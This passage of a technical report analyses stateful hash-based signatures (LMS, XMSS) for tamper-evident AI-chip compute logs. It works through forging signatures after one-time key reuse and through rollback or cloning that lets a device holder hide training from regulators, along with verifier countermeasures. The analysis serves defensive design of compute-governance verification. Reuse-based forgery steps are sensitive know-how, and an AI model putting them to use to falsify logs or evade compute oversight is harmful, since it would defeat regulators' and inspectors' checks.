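Key transfer moves the private key and its state to another device and deletes them from the first. Operators want this because they may need a key for more than 20 years, while Wiggers and colleagues put the expected lifetime of a signing device at 5 to 10 years. Transfer requires the old device to be working, so it cannot recover the key from a chip that has already failed. It also weakens the log, because the key identifies the chip. A device holder who could move the key might attach it to another chip with a faulty meter, so a log signer should not support transfer.

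Key rotation replaces the key instead of moving it. The chip uses its current key to sign the next public key, then switches to the new key. With LMS trees of height 20, a chip that signs every minute would need a new key about every two years, or six keys in ten years. Each tree would take about a billion hash calls to generate, compared with 34 billion for a tree of height 25. The chip has to reserve a leaf for signing the next public key, because a tree with no leaves left cannot sign anything.

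Rotation works only if the old key is still trustworthy, because someone who has stolen it can endorse a false successor. The verifier should therefore register each new key when the change happens and reject an endorsement that first appears years later.

Wiggers and colleagues reject a variant in which each exhausted tree signs the next one below it without limit. Signatures would grow longer with each new tree, and every tree would be allowed to sign both messages and new trees.

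### Choosing the index by entry number or time

The signer can also assign each one-time key to a particular message in advance. Wiggers and colleagues give the example of numbered software versions, where each version has its own leaf. A log suits this even better because its entries already have serial numbers. If entry 5,000 always uses leaf 5,000, a verifier can reject any signature whose index doesn't match its entry, and can tell from a missing index that an entry is missing.

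The chip still needs reliable state, because it must now never issue the same entry number twice. The signer should also set the number itself. Cooper and colleagues point out, in discussing multi-tree keys, that an outside device cannot choose which leaf a compliant module uses, and that a glitch might make the module skip one. The signer can avoid a mismatch by advancing its index first and then writing that index into the entry as the serial number. If the power fails before the signer releases the signature, it leaves that number unused and records the restart in the next entry.

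Time can also determine the index. In an example from Wiggers and colleagues, a key's 1,024 leaves are divided into eight time windows of 128 leaves each. The signer may use only the current window's leaves, and loses any that are unused when the window ends. The weekly trees in the previous section work the same way, with 522 windows.

At the extreme, each minute of the reference log could have its own leaf. After a restart, the chip could wait for the next minute to begin, and with a perfect clock it would never reuse a leaf. But the clock would be the only protection against reuse. If it moved back by an hour, the chip would sign again with the last 60 leaves. If it jumped forward by five years, the chip would lose half the key's leaves. A chip whose clock stops when it loses power has to get the time from outside, possibly from a network that the device holder controls.

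Riou proposed a time-based scheme for code signing on the mailing list, in which a replacement module waits for the next time slot before signing. Goodman replied that customers may want signers to work offline, and that a signer that depends on an outside time source is an easy target for denial of service. Both points apply to a logging chip. Time windows can still limit what a stolen key can sign. They also help the chip recover when it can't determine which leaves it has used this week, because it can wait for next week's tree. The chip should refuse any index below its stored counter, whatever the clock shows.

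### Why ordinary backups are dangerous

Restoring an LMS or XMSS private key from a backup that includes the index is dangerous if the signer has made even one signature since the backup. Most other signature schemes don't have this problem because their private keys never change.

Suppose a technician backs up a chip's key on 1 March, when the next leaf is 5,000. By 31 March the chip has signed another 43,200 entries and reached leaf 48,200. The chip then fails, and the technician loads the backup into a replacement. The first new entry reuses leaf 5,000. If nobody notices, the replacement will reuse another leaf every minute for 30 days, and the log already contains the earlier signature from each of those leaves.

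Riou suggested backing up the seed and handling the counter separately. The seed would need the same care as any other private key, but several devices could keep copies of the counter, which isn't secret. Sorce and Mike Ounsworth of Entrust objected that this makes it easier for two systems to use the same tree with different counters. Riou replied that the seed is meant to be reused, and later explained that in one version of the design an arbiter module makes the signing modules update the counter one at a time. Ounsworth, who took the design to allow only one active copy of the key, accepted that a small counter is easier to synchronise than a whole private key. For a compute log, someone would have to supply the current counter value after a chip fails. The highest index in the log would be a natural source, but the device holder may have the only complete copy and could leave out the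 most recent entries.

Wiggers and colleagues describe a safer backup that contains only unused trees. The signer generates spare lower trees one at a time and signs each root with the upper tree. It then exports the seed, a hash of the seed and the signature on the root, and deletes the seed from the module. If all the working modules fail, an operator imports one spare seed into a new module, checks it against the hash and deletes the seed from the backup. Nobody has signed a message with that tree, so there is no old index to restore. The method still fails if someone loads the same seed into two modules. SP 800-208 also currently forbids exporting the seed.

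Even this kind of backup would put signing secrets outside a logging chip, where a thief could use them to sign false entries without opening the chip. If the backup included seeds for past weeks, it would also cancel the benefit of erasing them.

### Enrolling a new key instead

A logging chip doesn't need a backup of its private key, because a replacement chip can start with a new key. If 1% of a fleet of 100,000 chips failed every year, the verifier would add about 1,000 public keys a year, or 56 kilobytes. The log entries do need ordinary backups, which carry no risk of state reuse.

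A replacement could go as follows:

1. The verifier records the last valid entry from the old chip, including its leaf index and chain digest.
2. It closes the old key and rejects any later entries signed with it.
3. The new chip generates its own key, and the manufacturer or an inspector confirms that the public key came from that chip.
4. The first entry in the new log includes the last digest from the old one.

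The device holder might falsely claim that a chip has failed to keep using it without a log, so the verifier should ask to inspect or collect the old chip before accepting the replacement. A chip that still works but can't establish its current index should retire the key, or at least the current tree, rather than guess the index. Cooper and colleagues note that revoking keys quickly and reliably is often difficult in practice, but a log verifier that controls its own list of accepted keys avoids much of that difficulty.

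Redundancy matters more for a module that enrols many chips under one upper tree. If that module fails, existing chips can keep signing, but no new ones can join. Cooper and colleagues propose creating several upper keys on different modules and having verifiers accept all of them. The regulator could then enrol new chips as long as one of those modules still worked, without copying any private key.

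## What an attacker gains when a one-time key signs twice

If the safeguards for the state fail and a one-time key signs two different digests, anyone who has both signatures can try to forge a third without any secret from the chip. The amount of work depends on how the two digests compare, but the owner of a large data centre could nearly always do it.

The forger does not learn the seed or any other one-time key. Reusing a key in a bottom tree therefore exposes only the log entries at one leaf index to forgery. Reusing a key in an upper tree is much worse, because the forger can replace a whole lower tree.

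### What two signatures reveal

Two signatures from the same key reveal two values on each Winternitz chain. The earlier one is more useful, because anyone can hash it forwards to all the later ones. If the two digests have digits a and b on some chain, the forger can produce the right value for any digit d that satisfies

d ≥ min(a, b).

A third digest is forgeable if this holds on every chain, including the checksum chains.

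Take a digest of only two base-4 digits. The checksum is (3 − N₀) + (3 − N₁), which is at most 6 and takes two more base-4 digits, so the key has four chains. Suppose it signs the digests (0,3) and (3,0), which both have the checksum 3, or 03 in base 4:

| Digest | First digit | Second digit | Checksum, first digit | Checksum, second digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,3) | x₀ | H³(x₁) | x₂ | H³(x₃) |
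| (3,0) | H³(x₀) | x₁ | x₂ | H³(x₃) |
| Earliest value available | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | H³(x₃) |

The forger now has the starting secrets of both digest chains and could sign any two digits. But the forger still has the last checksum chain only at position 3, so the new digest's checksum must end in 3. The only such checksum is 3 itself, so the two digits must add up to 3. Apart from the two signed digests, only (1,2) and (2,1) qualify. To sign (1,2), the forger reveals H(x₀), H²(x₁), x₂ and H³(x₃).

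The forger gains much more if the key signs the digests (0,3) and (1,1). Their checksums are 3 and 4, or 03 and 10 in base 4. Together, the two signatures reveal position 0 on both checksum chains, so the checksum no longer restricts the forger. The forger can sign any digest whose second digit is at least 1. That covers 12 of the 16 possible digests, ten of which the key never signed.

### Turning a forgeable digest into a false log entry

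The forger cannot choose a convenient digest directly, because the digest is a hash of the entry and a randomizer. But the verifier takes the randomizer from the signature, so the forger can keep the false entry fixed and vary the randomizer to get different digests.

Suppose a power failure made a chip sign both its 14:07 and its 14:12 entry with leaf 5,000 of an LMS tree. The forger proceeds as follows:

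1. They write the false entry.
2. They pick a randomizer C and compute the digest Q = H(I ‖ 5000 ‖ D ‖ C ‖ entry) and its checksum.
3. They compare each digit with the earlier of the two revealed positions on that chain. If any digit is too low, they return to step 2 with another randomizer.
4. For each chain, they take the earlier revealed value and hash it forwards to the digit they need.
5. They add the leaf index, the successful randomizer and the authentication path, which they copy from either genuine signature.

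Nearly all the work is repeating steps 2 and 3. The finished signature passes every check in the LMS specification. The same method works for XMSS. An honest XMSS signer computes the randomizer from a secret key, but the verifier does not have that key and cannot tell whether the signer computed it that way.

The forger needs both signatures but only one of the two signed entries. *Oops, I did it again revisited; another look at reusing one-time signatures* (Fluhrer, 2023) explains how to reconstruct the other entry's digest. On each chain, the forger hashes the earlier value forwards until it matches the later one, and the number of steps gives the difference between the two digests' digits for that chain. A log that publishes its signatures but keeps its entries confidential is therefore still exposed to anyone who knows one of the two entries.

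### How much work a forgery takes

Leon Groot Bruinderink and Andreas Hülsing estimated the work with a simplified model. They treated all the digits, including those of the checksum, as random and independent. A random third digit in base b is then at least as large as the smaller of two others with probability

p = (b + 1)(4b − 1) / 6b².

For b = 16, p is about 0.70. All 67 digits have to pass, which happens with probability p⁶⁷, or about 2⁻³⁴·⁸⁵. The forger therefore needs about 2³⁴·⁸⁵ attempts. Fluhrer lists the values that this model gives for the parameter sets in use:

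| Digest length | Base b | Chains | Estimated security after one reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 16 | 67 | 34.85 bits |
| 256 bits | 256 | 34 | 19.75 bits |
| 192 bits | 16 | 51 | 26.53 bits |
| 192 bits | 256 | 26 | 15.10 bits |

Longer chains make reuse more dangerous because the forger has fewer digits to match. Shorter chains help only a little, since the same formula gives 51 bits in base 2, and the one-time signature is then 8,516 bytes, compared with 2,180 in base 16.

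The model wrongly treats the checksum as independent of the digest. Fluhrer shows this by applying the model to a key that has signed only once. With base-16 digits and a 256-bit digest, the model gives a random second digest a probability of about 2⁻⁶¹ of being forgeable. The checksum actually rules out every digest except the one the key signed, so the true probability is 2⁻²⁵⁶.

#### Counting the forgeable digests

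Fluhrer instead counts the forgeable digests exactly for a given pair of signed ones. This would be hopeless one digest at a time, but the checksum depends only on the sum of the digits, which allows a shortcut:

1. For each possible sum, count the ways to choose the digits so that each one is at or above the earlier revealed position on its chain. The count can proceed one digit at a time, with each step building on the last.
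2. Work out the checksum that belongs to each sum, and discard the sums whose checksum digits are too low.
3. Add up the remaining counts to get the number of forgeable digests, k.

For an n-bit digest, the forger needs 2ⁿ/k attempts on average. In the first toy case, both digest chains are available from position 0, and four combinations of digits add up to 3. So k = 4, and the forger needs 16/4 = 4 attempts. (The list of conditions in the paper's appendix prints the inequalities the wrong way round. The main text has them right.)

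Fluhrer ran this count on many random pairs of digests, made by hashing short messages such as "Good message 12" and "Good message 13". Random pairs are a suitable model because the randomizer prevents anyone but the signer from controlling the digests.

The result is a range of security levels instead of a single number, because forgery gets easier the more the two digests differ. The older estimates are mostly too pessimistic, although for most settings there is a small chance that the security falls below them. With 256-bit digests and base-256 digits, for example, the true security is above 19.75 bits for about 99.8% of pairs. But none of the settings is safe. Even the strongest, a 256-bit digest in base 16, keeps at least 80 bits of security in only 1.4% of cases.

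#### Why the results have two peaks

For 256-bit digests in base 16, Fluhrer found that the difficulty of forgery clusters around two levels, depending on the first of the three checksum digits. Forgery is much harder when both signed digests have the same first checksum digit. This digit is 1 for about 80.3% of random digests and 2 for nearly all the rest, so two random digests share it about 68.4% of the time.

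For example, suppose the two checksums are 1D4 and 1E8 in hexadecimal. The earliest revealed positions on the checksum chains are 1, D and 4, so the forger needs a checksum whose middle digit is at least D. But the forger can only use digest digits at or above the revealed positions, and high digits make the checksum small. A random digest that passes the test on all 64 digest chains typically has a checksum near 325, or 145 in hexadecimal, whose middle digit of 4 is far below D.

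Now suppose the checksums are 1D4 and 208, a larger version of the second toy case. The earliest positions are 1, 0 and 4, so a checksum of 145 passes.

For a typical pair, about one random digest in 2⁴¹ passes the test on the 64 digest chains. With the checksum included, a rough calculation puts the easier cluster in the low 40s of bits and the harder cluster at around 60 bits.

#### What these numbers mean in time

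In the LMS specification, McGrew and colleagues report that one core of a 3.3 GHz Xeon took 2.6 milliseconds to verify a two-level signature with base-256 digits. That implies about 3.3 million hash calls per second. For an AI chip, the table below uses Shavit's speed estimate for the H100 and assumes a hash takes only 1,000 operations, an assumption that favours the forger. The table counts one hash call per attempt.

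| Security left | One Xeon core | One H100 | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 bits | 3 hours | Under a second | Under a second |
| 42 bits | 15 days | 4 seconds | Under a second |
| 60 bits | 11,000 years | 13 days | 12 seconds |
| 80 bits | 12 billion years | 38,000 years | 140 days |

A rival company with a few servers might fail to exploit an unlucky reuse, but a device holder with a large fleet would probably succeed because it already owns the hardware. A suitable quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would reduce an 80-bit search to about 40 bits.

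Security falls quickly with further reuse of the same key, because each extra signature can reveal an earlier position on each chain. By the same calculation as above, the revealed positions on the 64 digest chains cover one random digest in 2⁴¹ after two signatures, one in 2²⁷ after three and about one in 2²⁰ after four. A device holder who can roll back a chip once can probably do it again, so the figures for a single reuse are a better guide to accidental reuse than to a deliberate attack.

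### Which entries the forger can change

In a bottom tree, the forger can sign any false entry they like with the reused leaf index, repeating the search for each one. They cannot change the index, because it is part of the hash input. If the verifier requires each entry to use the leaf with the same number, reuse of leaf 5,000 lets the forger replace only entry 5,000.

The log's hash chain limits the damage further. A false entry 5,000 changes the chain digest, so the genuine signature on entry 5,001 no longer verifies. The forgery goes undetected only if nobody checks the later entries against the chain, if entry 5,000 is the last one, or if the later leaves have also signed twice, as they would after a long rollback. But if the log keeps only its latest signature, which covers every earlier entry, and that leaf has signed twice, the forger can rewrite the whole log.

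If an upper leaf in a multi-tree key signs two different lower roots, an attacker can forge that leaf's signature on the root of a tree they generated. Because they hold all of that tree's one-time keys, they can then sign every entry below the reused leaf without further searching.

The search works differently in HSS than in multi-tree XMSS because HSS signs the public key of a lower tree like an ordinary message, with a randomizer. The forger generates one false tree and varies the randomizer until they get a digest whose signature they can forge. For a lower tree of height 15 with base-16 digits, generating the tree takes about 33 million hash calls, far fewer than the search needs.

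XMSS^MT signs the lower root directly, without hashing it or adding a randomizer, so the forger needs a new root for every attempt. Fluhrer describes a faster method than building a complete tree each time. The forger builds only the left half of the tree and picks an arbitrary value for the node at the top of the right half. Changing that value gives a new root with only one tree hash. When the forger finds a forgeable root, they can sign with any leaf in the left half.

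The forger could also vary only the rightmost leaf and keep the rest of the tree. Each attempt would then take one tree hash per level, or ten for a tree of height 10, and the forger would lose only one of the 1,024 leaves. The lack of a randomizer therefore protects XMSS^MT very little.

| Reused leaf | What the forger varies | What the forger can then sign |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom tree, either scheme | Randomizer | Any entry at that one index, with a new search for each |
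| Upper tree, HSS | Randomizer | Every entry below that leaf |
| Upper tree, XMSS^MT | One node of the false tree | Half the entries below that leaf, or nearly all with a slower search |

In the design with weekly trees, signing twice with upper leaf 60 would let a forger rewrite all 10,080 entries of week 60. If the reused leaf is in the top tree of a three-level key, the forger can replace every tree below that leaf at both lower levels. The worst case is a regulator's module whose upper tree enrols a fleet of chips, because a forger could use one reused leaf to enrol a fictitious chip and write its entire log.

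Signing all the weekly roots at the start and then erasing the upper seed helps here too. Once the seed is gone, rolling back the counter cannot make an upper leaf sign again. An inspector present during setup needs to make sure each upper leaf signs only one root.

### Signing the same entry again after a crash

In LMS, signing an entry twice with the same leaf can be a serious mistake, even if the entry has not changed. A chip might do this if it loses power after signing an entry but before delivering the signature, because signing the entry again after restarting is the obvious remedy.

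Cooper and colleagues require an LMS signer to use a new random value, called the randomizer, for each signature. If the signer signs the same log entry again after a power failure, using the same one-time key, that key has therefore signed two different digests. If the first signature had left the signer before the power failed, someone who has both signatures can forge one for another entry.

XMSS behaves differently. Huelsing and colleagues define its randomizer as

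r = PRF(SK_PRF, toByte(idx, 32)),

where PRF is a pseudorandom function, SK_PRF is a secret key and idx is the leaf index. The same leaf always gives the same randomizer, so signing the same entry again produces the same digest and an identical signature. Nobody learns anything new from the second copy.

This protection applies only when the two entries are identical to the last bit. A log entry usually contains a time and a running count of operations. If the restarted chip reads its clock again or records the power failure in the entry, the digest changes, and XMSS is as exposed as LMS. In any case, Cooper and colleagues forbid a compliant module from generating two signatures with the same one-time key in either scheme.

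A log signer has two safe choices. It can sign the entry again with the next unused leaf and accept a gap in the indexes. Or it can store the finished signature before releasing it and send the stored copy after a restart. The second option needs a few kilobytes of non-volatile memory and avoids the gap if the write finished before the power failed.

The same problem is more dangerous in multi-tree keys. Some programs save memory by regenerating the upper tree's signature on the current lower root for every entry. According to Cooper and colleagues, this produces the same signature each time as long as the randomizer stays the same. XMSS^MT has no randomizer at this level, so the signature is always the same.

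If an HSS signer re-signed the lower tree's public key with a new randomizer for every log entry, and signed one entry a minute, it would use the same upper leaf 1,440 times a day, each time on a different digest. After about 200 signatures, it would almost certainly have revealed the starting secret of each of the 64 digest chains. A forger could then sign practically any lower tree at the first attempt.

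Programmers can avoid this by computing the randomizer from fixed inputs, so that the same root always gets the same signature. The cryptography library purecrypto does this for the upper levels of an HSS key by hashing the tree identifier, the leaf index, the secret seed and the message. But this breaks the NIST rule that the randomizer must come from a random bit generator, and it does not help if the leaf signs a different root. Compliant modules don't need this workaround because they sign each root only once. Cooper and colleagues warn that programs that sign the root repeatedly are also vulnerable to hardware faults, since an error during the computation can make the key sign a second, different value.

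### Choosing digests that survive one reuse

A signer can also prepare for key reuse by making its signatures less useful to a forger. Duif and Meijer (2026), in *Signing It Twice*, propose that the signer repeat the randomized hashing step until it finds a digest with particular properties, and sign only that digest. If a key later signs twice, at least 80 bits of security remain in 99% of cases. Without the method, the corresponding level would be 31 bits, which a single Xeon core could break in about 11 minutes. The signer repeats the hashing step 1.4 million times on average, though much less hashing gives only slightly lower security.

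Fluhrer's two peaks suggest why choosing digests can help. Suppose a signer with 256-bit digests and base-16 digits accepted only digests with the checksum 1FF. Any two signatures would then reveal the checksum chains at positions 1, F and F, so a forger would in practice need a digest with the same checksum, as in the first toy case. About one random digest in 130 has this checksum, so the signer would find one quickly. By a rough estimate, a typical reuse would leave more than 70 bits of security, compared with about 60 at the harder of Fluhrer's two peaks. This example only illustrates the principle, and nobody has tested it as a design.

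#### Whether a logging chip could afford it

The full method, with 1.4 million steps, would take far more computation than an ordinary signature with base-16 digits, which takes about 500 hash calls. But a logging chip signs rarely. If it signs only the 32-byte digest of its hash chain, the hash input is 86 bytes long, which SHA-256 processes in two runs of its compression function. Each signature then takes about 2.8 million runs on average.

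| Signer | Average time per signature |
|---|---|
| Xeon core, at the rate above | 0.8 seconds |
| Dedicated SHA-256 circuit at 100 MHz, 65 clock cycles per run | 1.8 seconds |
| Small processor in software, 100 times slower than the Xeon core | 85 seconds |

The circuit and the small processor are assumed examples, not measured products. All three could keep up with the hourly log, but the small processor would be too slow to sign every minute. Signing time also varies because each attempt succeeds or fails by chance. About one signature in 22,000 would take more than ten times the average, or about 240 signatures in the ten-year minute-by-minute log. With a dedicated circuit, each of these slow signatures would take more than 18 seconds, but nearly all would still finish within the minute.

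The verifier would not need to change, because it accepts any randomizer. LMS suits the method better than XMSS, because the XMSS specification fixes the randomizer for each leaf. It is less clear whether the method complies with SP 800-208. The signer still draws every candidate from a random bit generator, but it then selects which ones to keep, and a testing laboratory would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

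For a chip with a hash circuit, the method is a practical protection against a single accident, such as a lost counter update, but it does not justify a weaker counter. Duif and Meijer's result holds only if the key signs no more than twice, and a device holder who can restore an old state can make it sign a third time. Even after a single reuse, 80 bits of security may not be enough against the owner of 100,000 AI chips, who has years to work on the one log entry that matters.

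## Rollback and cloning of a log signer, and how a verifier can notice

Rollback returns a signer to an earlier stored state, while cloning gives two live signers the same private key and state. Either can happen by accident, and either can make a one-time key sign twice. In a log, they also cause a problem without any forgery, because a device holder who rolls back a chip gets a second record of its work with valid signatures from the chip itself.

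A rolled-back or cloned chip uses the same leaf indexes again, which a verifier can notice only if it sees signatures from both records. The device holder usually decides which signatures anyone sees.

### How repetition happens

McGrew and colleagues divide the failures into two groups. In a synchronisation failure, the stored key does not advance in step with the copy in working memory. In cloning, two or more systems use copies of one key without coordinating. They count a restored backup as cloning, but it is rollback as defined here if only one copy runs afterwards. They also note that restoring a backup leaves the number of running signers unchanged, while each copy of a virtual machine adds one.

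If the chip's clock is reliable, the times in the entries help to tell rollback from cloning.

| Event | Type | Likely pattern in the signatures |
|---|---|---|
| The power fails before a new index reaches storage | Rollback | One leaf signs twice, before and after the power failure |
| A technician restores last month's backup | Rollback | A long run of leaves signs twice, and the second run starts after the first has ended |
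| A signing program splits into two processes | Cloning | Both processes use the same leaves at about the same time |
| An administrator copies a running virtual machine | Cloning | The same, for as long as both copies run |

McGrew and colleagues think copying of stored keys may not be a concern on a system dedicated to signing, but they consider it a significant risk on general-purpose computers. Wiggers and colleagues expect that copied virtual machines may become a more common problem as users move work to cloud providers. Running the log signer in dedicated hardware prevents most accidental copying, but it protects less well against a device holder who wants a second copy and has years to try to make one.

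A signer can also check whether its own state has been restored from a backup. *SHRINCS*, a proposal on a Bitcoin developers' forum for signatures with a stateful and a stateless mode, describes users who clone a whole operating system while recovering from a disk backup. It sketches a remedy it calls "half-baked". The signing program keeps a hash of its current state in a TPM, a small security chip in many computers, where disk backups cannot reach it. Before signing, the program compares this hash with the state on disk. If they differ, it switches permanently to the stateless mode. The check fails if two signing operations run at once, because both can read the same state before either updates it.

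A logging chip that handles one request at a time would avoid that flaw. If the comparison failed, the chip could retire the current tree and sign a fault report with the next tree. This would catch a technician who rolls back the state by mistake, but it would stop a device holder from doing so deliberately only if the holder cannot also restore the stored hash.

### Two histories from one chip

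Suppose a chip signs one log entry every minute, and its next unused leaf at the start of Monday is 5,000. It trains a model all day and signs 1,440 entries with leaves 5,000 to 6,439. At midnight on Monday night, the holder restores the state from the end of Sunday. The chip sits idle on Tuesday and signs another 1,440 entries with the same leaves.

The holder now has two logs. One ends with a busy Monday, and the other goes from Sunday to an idle Tuesday, as if the chip had been switched off on Monday. The hash chain is intact in both because the restored state included the digest of Sunday's last entry. The holder could show the first log to a customer who wants proof of where a model was trained, and the second to a regulator.

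Deleting Monday's entries without the rollback would leave a gap, because Tuesday's log would start at leaf 6,440 and the verifier would see that 1,440 leaves were missing. The rollback removes this gap. At Shavit's speed estimate, 100,000 chips could perform 8.6 × 10²⁴ hidden operations in one such day, and two days would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

Cloning doesn't even require a day of apparent downtime. One copy of the key can sign entries for a chip in training while another signs entries for an idle chip, using the same indexes and times.

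None of this breaks the mathematics of LMS or XMSS, because the chip itself produced every signature.

Forward security does not help either, because the restored state contains keys that the chip has since erased. By the start of week 300, the chip with weekly trees has erased the seeds for weeks 60 to 299, but a copy of its state from the start of week 60 still contains them. Once the holder restores that copy, the chip can sign entries for week 60 again, and the holder never needs to read a seed. The formal definition does not cover this case, because it assumes that an attacker who breaks in during week 300 gets only that week's key.

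If a holder can roll back only the counter, erasing seeds still limits the rollback to the start of the current week, because the chip cannot recover the erased seeds.

### Blaming an outside forger

Two signatures from one leaf make forgery feasible, so the holder can also use leaf reuse to disown a genuine entry. Suppose an inspector has an entry from leaf 5,000 that records unreported training. The holder rolls the chip back, makes it sign two harmless entries with leaf 5,000, and publishes them. The holder can then claim that an outsider used these signatures to forge the inspector's entry. The inspector can't disprove this from the signature alone, because a forged signature passes the same checks as a genuine one.

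Publishing the whole private key would support a similar excuse, but it would discredit the entire log, whereas reusing one leaf casts doubt on only one entry.

A holder who makes this excuse still admits a serious fault. A forger who never had the seed needs two genuine signatures from the same leaf, so the chip must have signed twice with that leaf even if the holder's story is true. If the verifier's rules penalise any reuse, the holder gains little from the excuse.

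Other evidence can contradict the holder's claim that the signature was forged. If leaf 5,001 has signed only once, only one version of entry 5,000 fits the hash chain that its signature covers. A verifier who received the disputed signature a minute after the chip made it can also argue that no forger would have had time to collect two other signatures and search for a third, because the reuse and the forgery would both have to happen within that minute.

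In XMSS, a verifier can also check the randomizer, which is the same in all genuine signatures from one leaf. A signature from that leaf with a different randomizer did not come from a chip that follows the specification. But a matching randomizer does not prove that a signature is genuine, because a forger can copy the randomizer and vary the wording of the false entry instead.

### The leaf index as a sequence number

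In a log signed with LMS or XMSS, the leaf indexes can serve as sequence numbers. For example, a chip uses leaf 0 to sign a test message, then signs one log entry an hour with leaves 1 to 10. The verifier might receive any of the following.

| Indexes received | What the verifier can conclude |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10, once each | It has one complete history up to leaf 10, but there may be another |
| 1 to 10, with 5, 6 and 7 twice | The chip reused its state, or someone else has its key |
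| 1 to 6 and 8 to 10 | The chip skipped leaf 7, or someone lost or withheld an entry |
| 1 to 7 | The chip may have stopped, or someone may have withheld later entries |

#### A duplicate

The verifier should first check that the two signatures cover different digests, since someone may just have sent the same signature twice. If the digests differ, the chip has probably returned to an earlier state. In this example, the chip signed with leaves 1 to 7, and then someone restored a state in which the next leaf was 5:

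```
1 -- 2 -- 3 -- 4 -- 5  -- 6  -- 7
                \
                 5' -- 6' -- 7' -- 8 -- 9 -- 10
```

A verifier who receives only the lower branch sees a complete log from 1 to 10.

A verifier has to check the hash chain as well as look for duplicate indexes, because it can see part of each branch without seeing any index twice. For example, the holder might submit entries 5, 6 and 7 before the rollback and 8, 9 and 10 after it. The chip computed the digest for entry 8 from 7′, the entry 7 it signed after the rollback, so the signature on entry 8 fails when the verifier recomputes the chain from the original 7.

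#### A gap

The hash chain can also help explain a missing index. If the digest for entry 8 follows directly from entry 6, the chip recorded nothing between them and skipped leaf 7. Otherwise, there was an entry 7, and someone has lost or withheld it.

This test works only if the chip itself stores its latest digest. If the holder could supply the digest after a restart, they could make a deleted entry look like a skipped leaf.

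#### A missing end

Nothing in signatures 1 to 7 shows whether the chip made an eighth. An inspector with access to the chip can learn more by having it sign a random number in a new entry. If the chip signs with leaf 11, it has already used leaves 8 to 10, and the inspector can ask for those entries. If it signs with leaf 8, either it has signed nothing since leaf 7 or someone has rolled it back.

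The signing schedule limits what rollback can hide. A chip that signs every hour should have used ten leaves ten hours after the log began. If it has used only seven, three hours are missing, and the holder has to explain why the chip was off. Rollback can hide what the chip did during those hours, but the verifier can still see that they are missing.

#### Multi-tree keys

An HSS signature has a leaf index for each level, so a repeated index does not always mean that a one-time key was reused. If the chip creates a new lower tree after each restart, as the LMS specification by McGrew and colleagues recommends, the lower index returns to 0. This is harmless because the new tree has a different identifier.

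With this arrangement, the verifier has to check whether any upper leaf has signed two different lower public keys. Each upper leaf should sign only one, although that signature appears in every entry from the lower tree. After a rollback, the restarted chip signs a new lower tree's public key with an upper leaf it has already used. Duplicates are easier to find in multi-tree XMSS because it has a single index for the whole key.

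### Explaining innocent gaps

Reserving leaves in blocks can create gaps in the leaf numbers even when no entry is withheld. Suppose the chip in the example has reserved leaves 6 to 10, and the power fails after it signs with leaf 7. It restarts at leaf 11, and the verifier cannot tell the unused leaves 8 to 10 from three withheld entries. A glitch in the signer can also make it skip a leaf.

The chip can account for a gap by signing a restart entry before it does anything else. In the example, the restart entry would use leaf 11 and record:

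- the number of this restart, which rises by one each time
- the index and chain digest of the last entry before the power failure
- the leaves that the chip has abandoned, here 8 to 10
- the time of the restart.

The verifier can then mark leaves 8 to 10 as closed. Any signature from leaf 9 would contradict the restart entry. A rollback also resets the restart number, so the verifier may later see two different entries that both describe the twelfth restart.

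*Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) is a precedent from ordinary system logging. It specifies signatures for the messages that computers send to a central log, partly so that the recipient can detect missing ones. The signature blocks have fields for a reboot session ID, a block counter and the number of the first message.

A restart entry can record only what the chip's memory retained through the power failure. If the chip kept its exact position in volatile memory, the entry can show that the chip had reserved leaves 6 to 10, but not that it had stopped at 7. This is another reason to store the index and the digest in non-volatile memory after every entry.

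The holder could also cut the power deliberately to make gaps look routine. The verifier can check for this by comparing restarts across neighbouring chips, because a real power failure usually affects a whole rack or building. The verifier should inspect any chip that restarts far more often than the others.

### Who has to see the signatures

Wiggers and colleagues call detecting a reused index "trivial" if the verifier has access to every signature the signer has issued. On the mailing-list thread that Moody started, Ounsworth likewise suggested tracking used leaves by auditing the signatures. Full access is hard to ensure for a compute log because the device holder can withhold one of the two histories. To detect the reuse, someone has to receive signatures from both histories and compare them.

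The comparison takes little storage. If entries arrive in order, the verifier needs only each chip's latest index and chain digest to notice that the next entry doesn't fit. That is 36 bytes per chip, or 3.6 megabytes for 100,000 chips. To prove the fault to anyone else, though, the verifier must also keep the signatures.

#### Prompt submission

The chip can send each signature to the verifier immediately. If the holder restores Sunday's state after the verifier has received the signature for leaf 6,439, the next signature will use leaf 5,000, and the verifier will notice the rollback within a minute.

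The holder could disconnect the chip on Monday morning, let it train, and restore Sunday's state before reconnecting it. The verifier would then find no duplicate index, only a one-day gap in the log. Shavit's chip would prevent this because it waits for the server's acknowledgement before resuming work. The acknowledgement could also include the highest index the server has received, and a fresh random number from the chip so that the holder could not replay an old acknowledgement. A restored chip would not sign if its own index was too low, which would also prevent reuse after an accidental restoration. But this needs a reliable connection, which some data centres may not allow.

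#### A public log

The web already has a system for making signers show everyone the same records. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website, and a company that issues certificates can issue a false one. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) addresses this with public, append-only logs of issued certificates, which website owners can search for any they never requested. Wiggers and colleagues name Certificate Transparency as a case where a public record of all signatures may already exist.

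For compute logs, each chip's signatures could go into a similar public log, and regulators and treaty partners would accept only entries that appear there. The holder could not then show each of them a different history. If the holder submitted signatures privately instead, two verifiers would have to share their records to get the same protection.

A fleet of 100,000 chips signing every minute would produce 144 million signatures a day. The public log could instead take one signature per chip per hour, or 2.4 million a day, because each signature covers all earlier entries in the hash chain. Publishing only signatures and digests would keep the entries confidential, but competitors could still see when each chip was running. The log's operator could also show different people different versions of the log, so verifiers would have to compare what they receive. Wiggers and colleagues warn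 that outside services such as transparency logs add cost, especially for offline systems.

#### Occasional inspection

Where no connection is possible, an inspector can record the latest index and digest during each visit. Any later history must extend that digest, so the holder cannot roll back past the visit without contradicting the inspector's record.

Between visits, the holder has much more freedom. Suppose the inspector records index 100,000 on 1 January and 250,000 on 1 July. A chip that signs once a minute would have used 260,640 leaves in those 181 days, but this one has used only 150,000. The missing 110,640 minutes are almost 77 days. The chip may have been switched off, or the holder may have used it and then rolled it back. The inspector would need other evidence, such as power records, to tell which.

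| Arrangement | How a rollback becomes visible | When | Can the holder show two verifiers different histories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt submission | Repeated index or unexpected silence | Within minutes | Yes, unless they share records |
| Public log | Repeated index or unexpected silence | By the next publication | No, if both check the same log |
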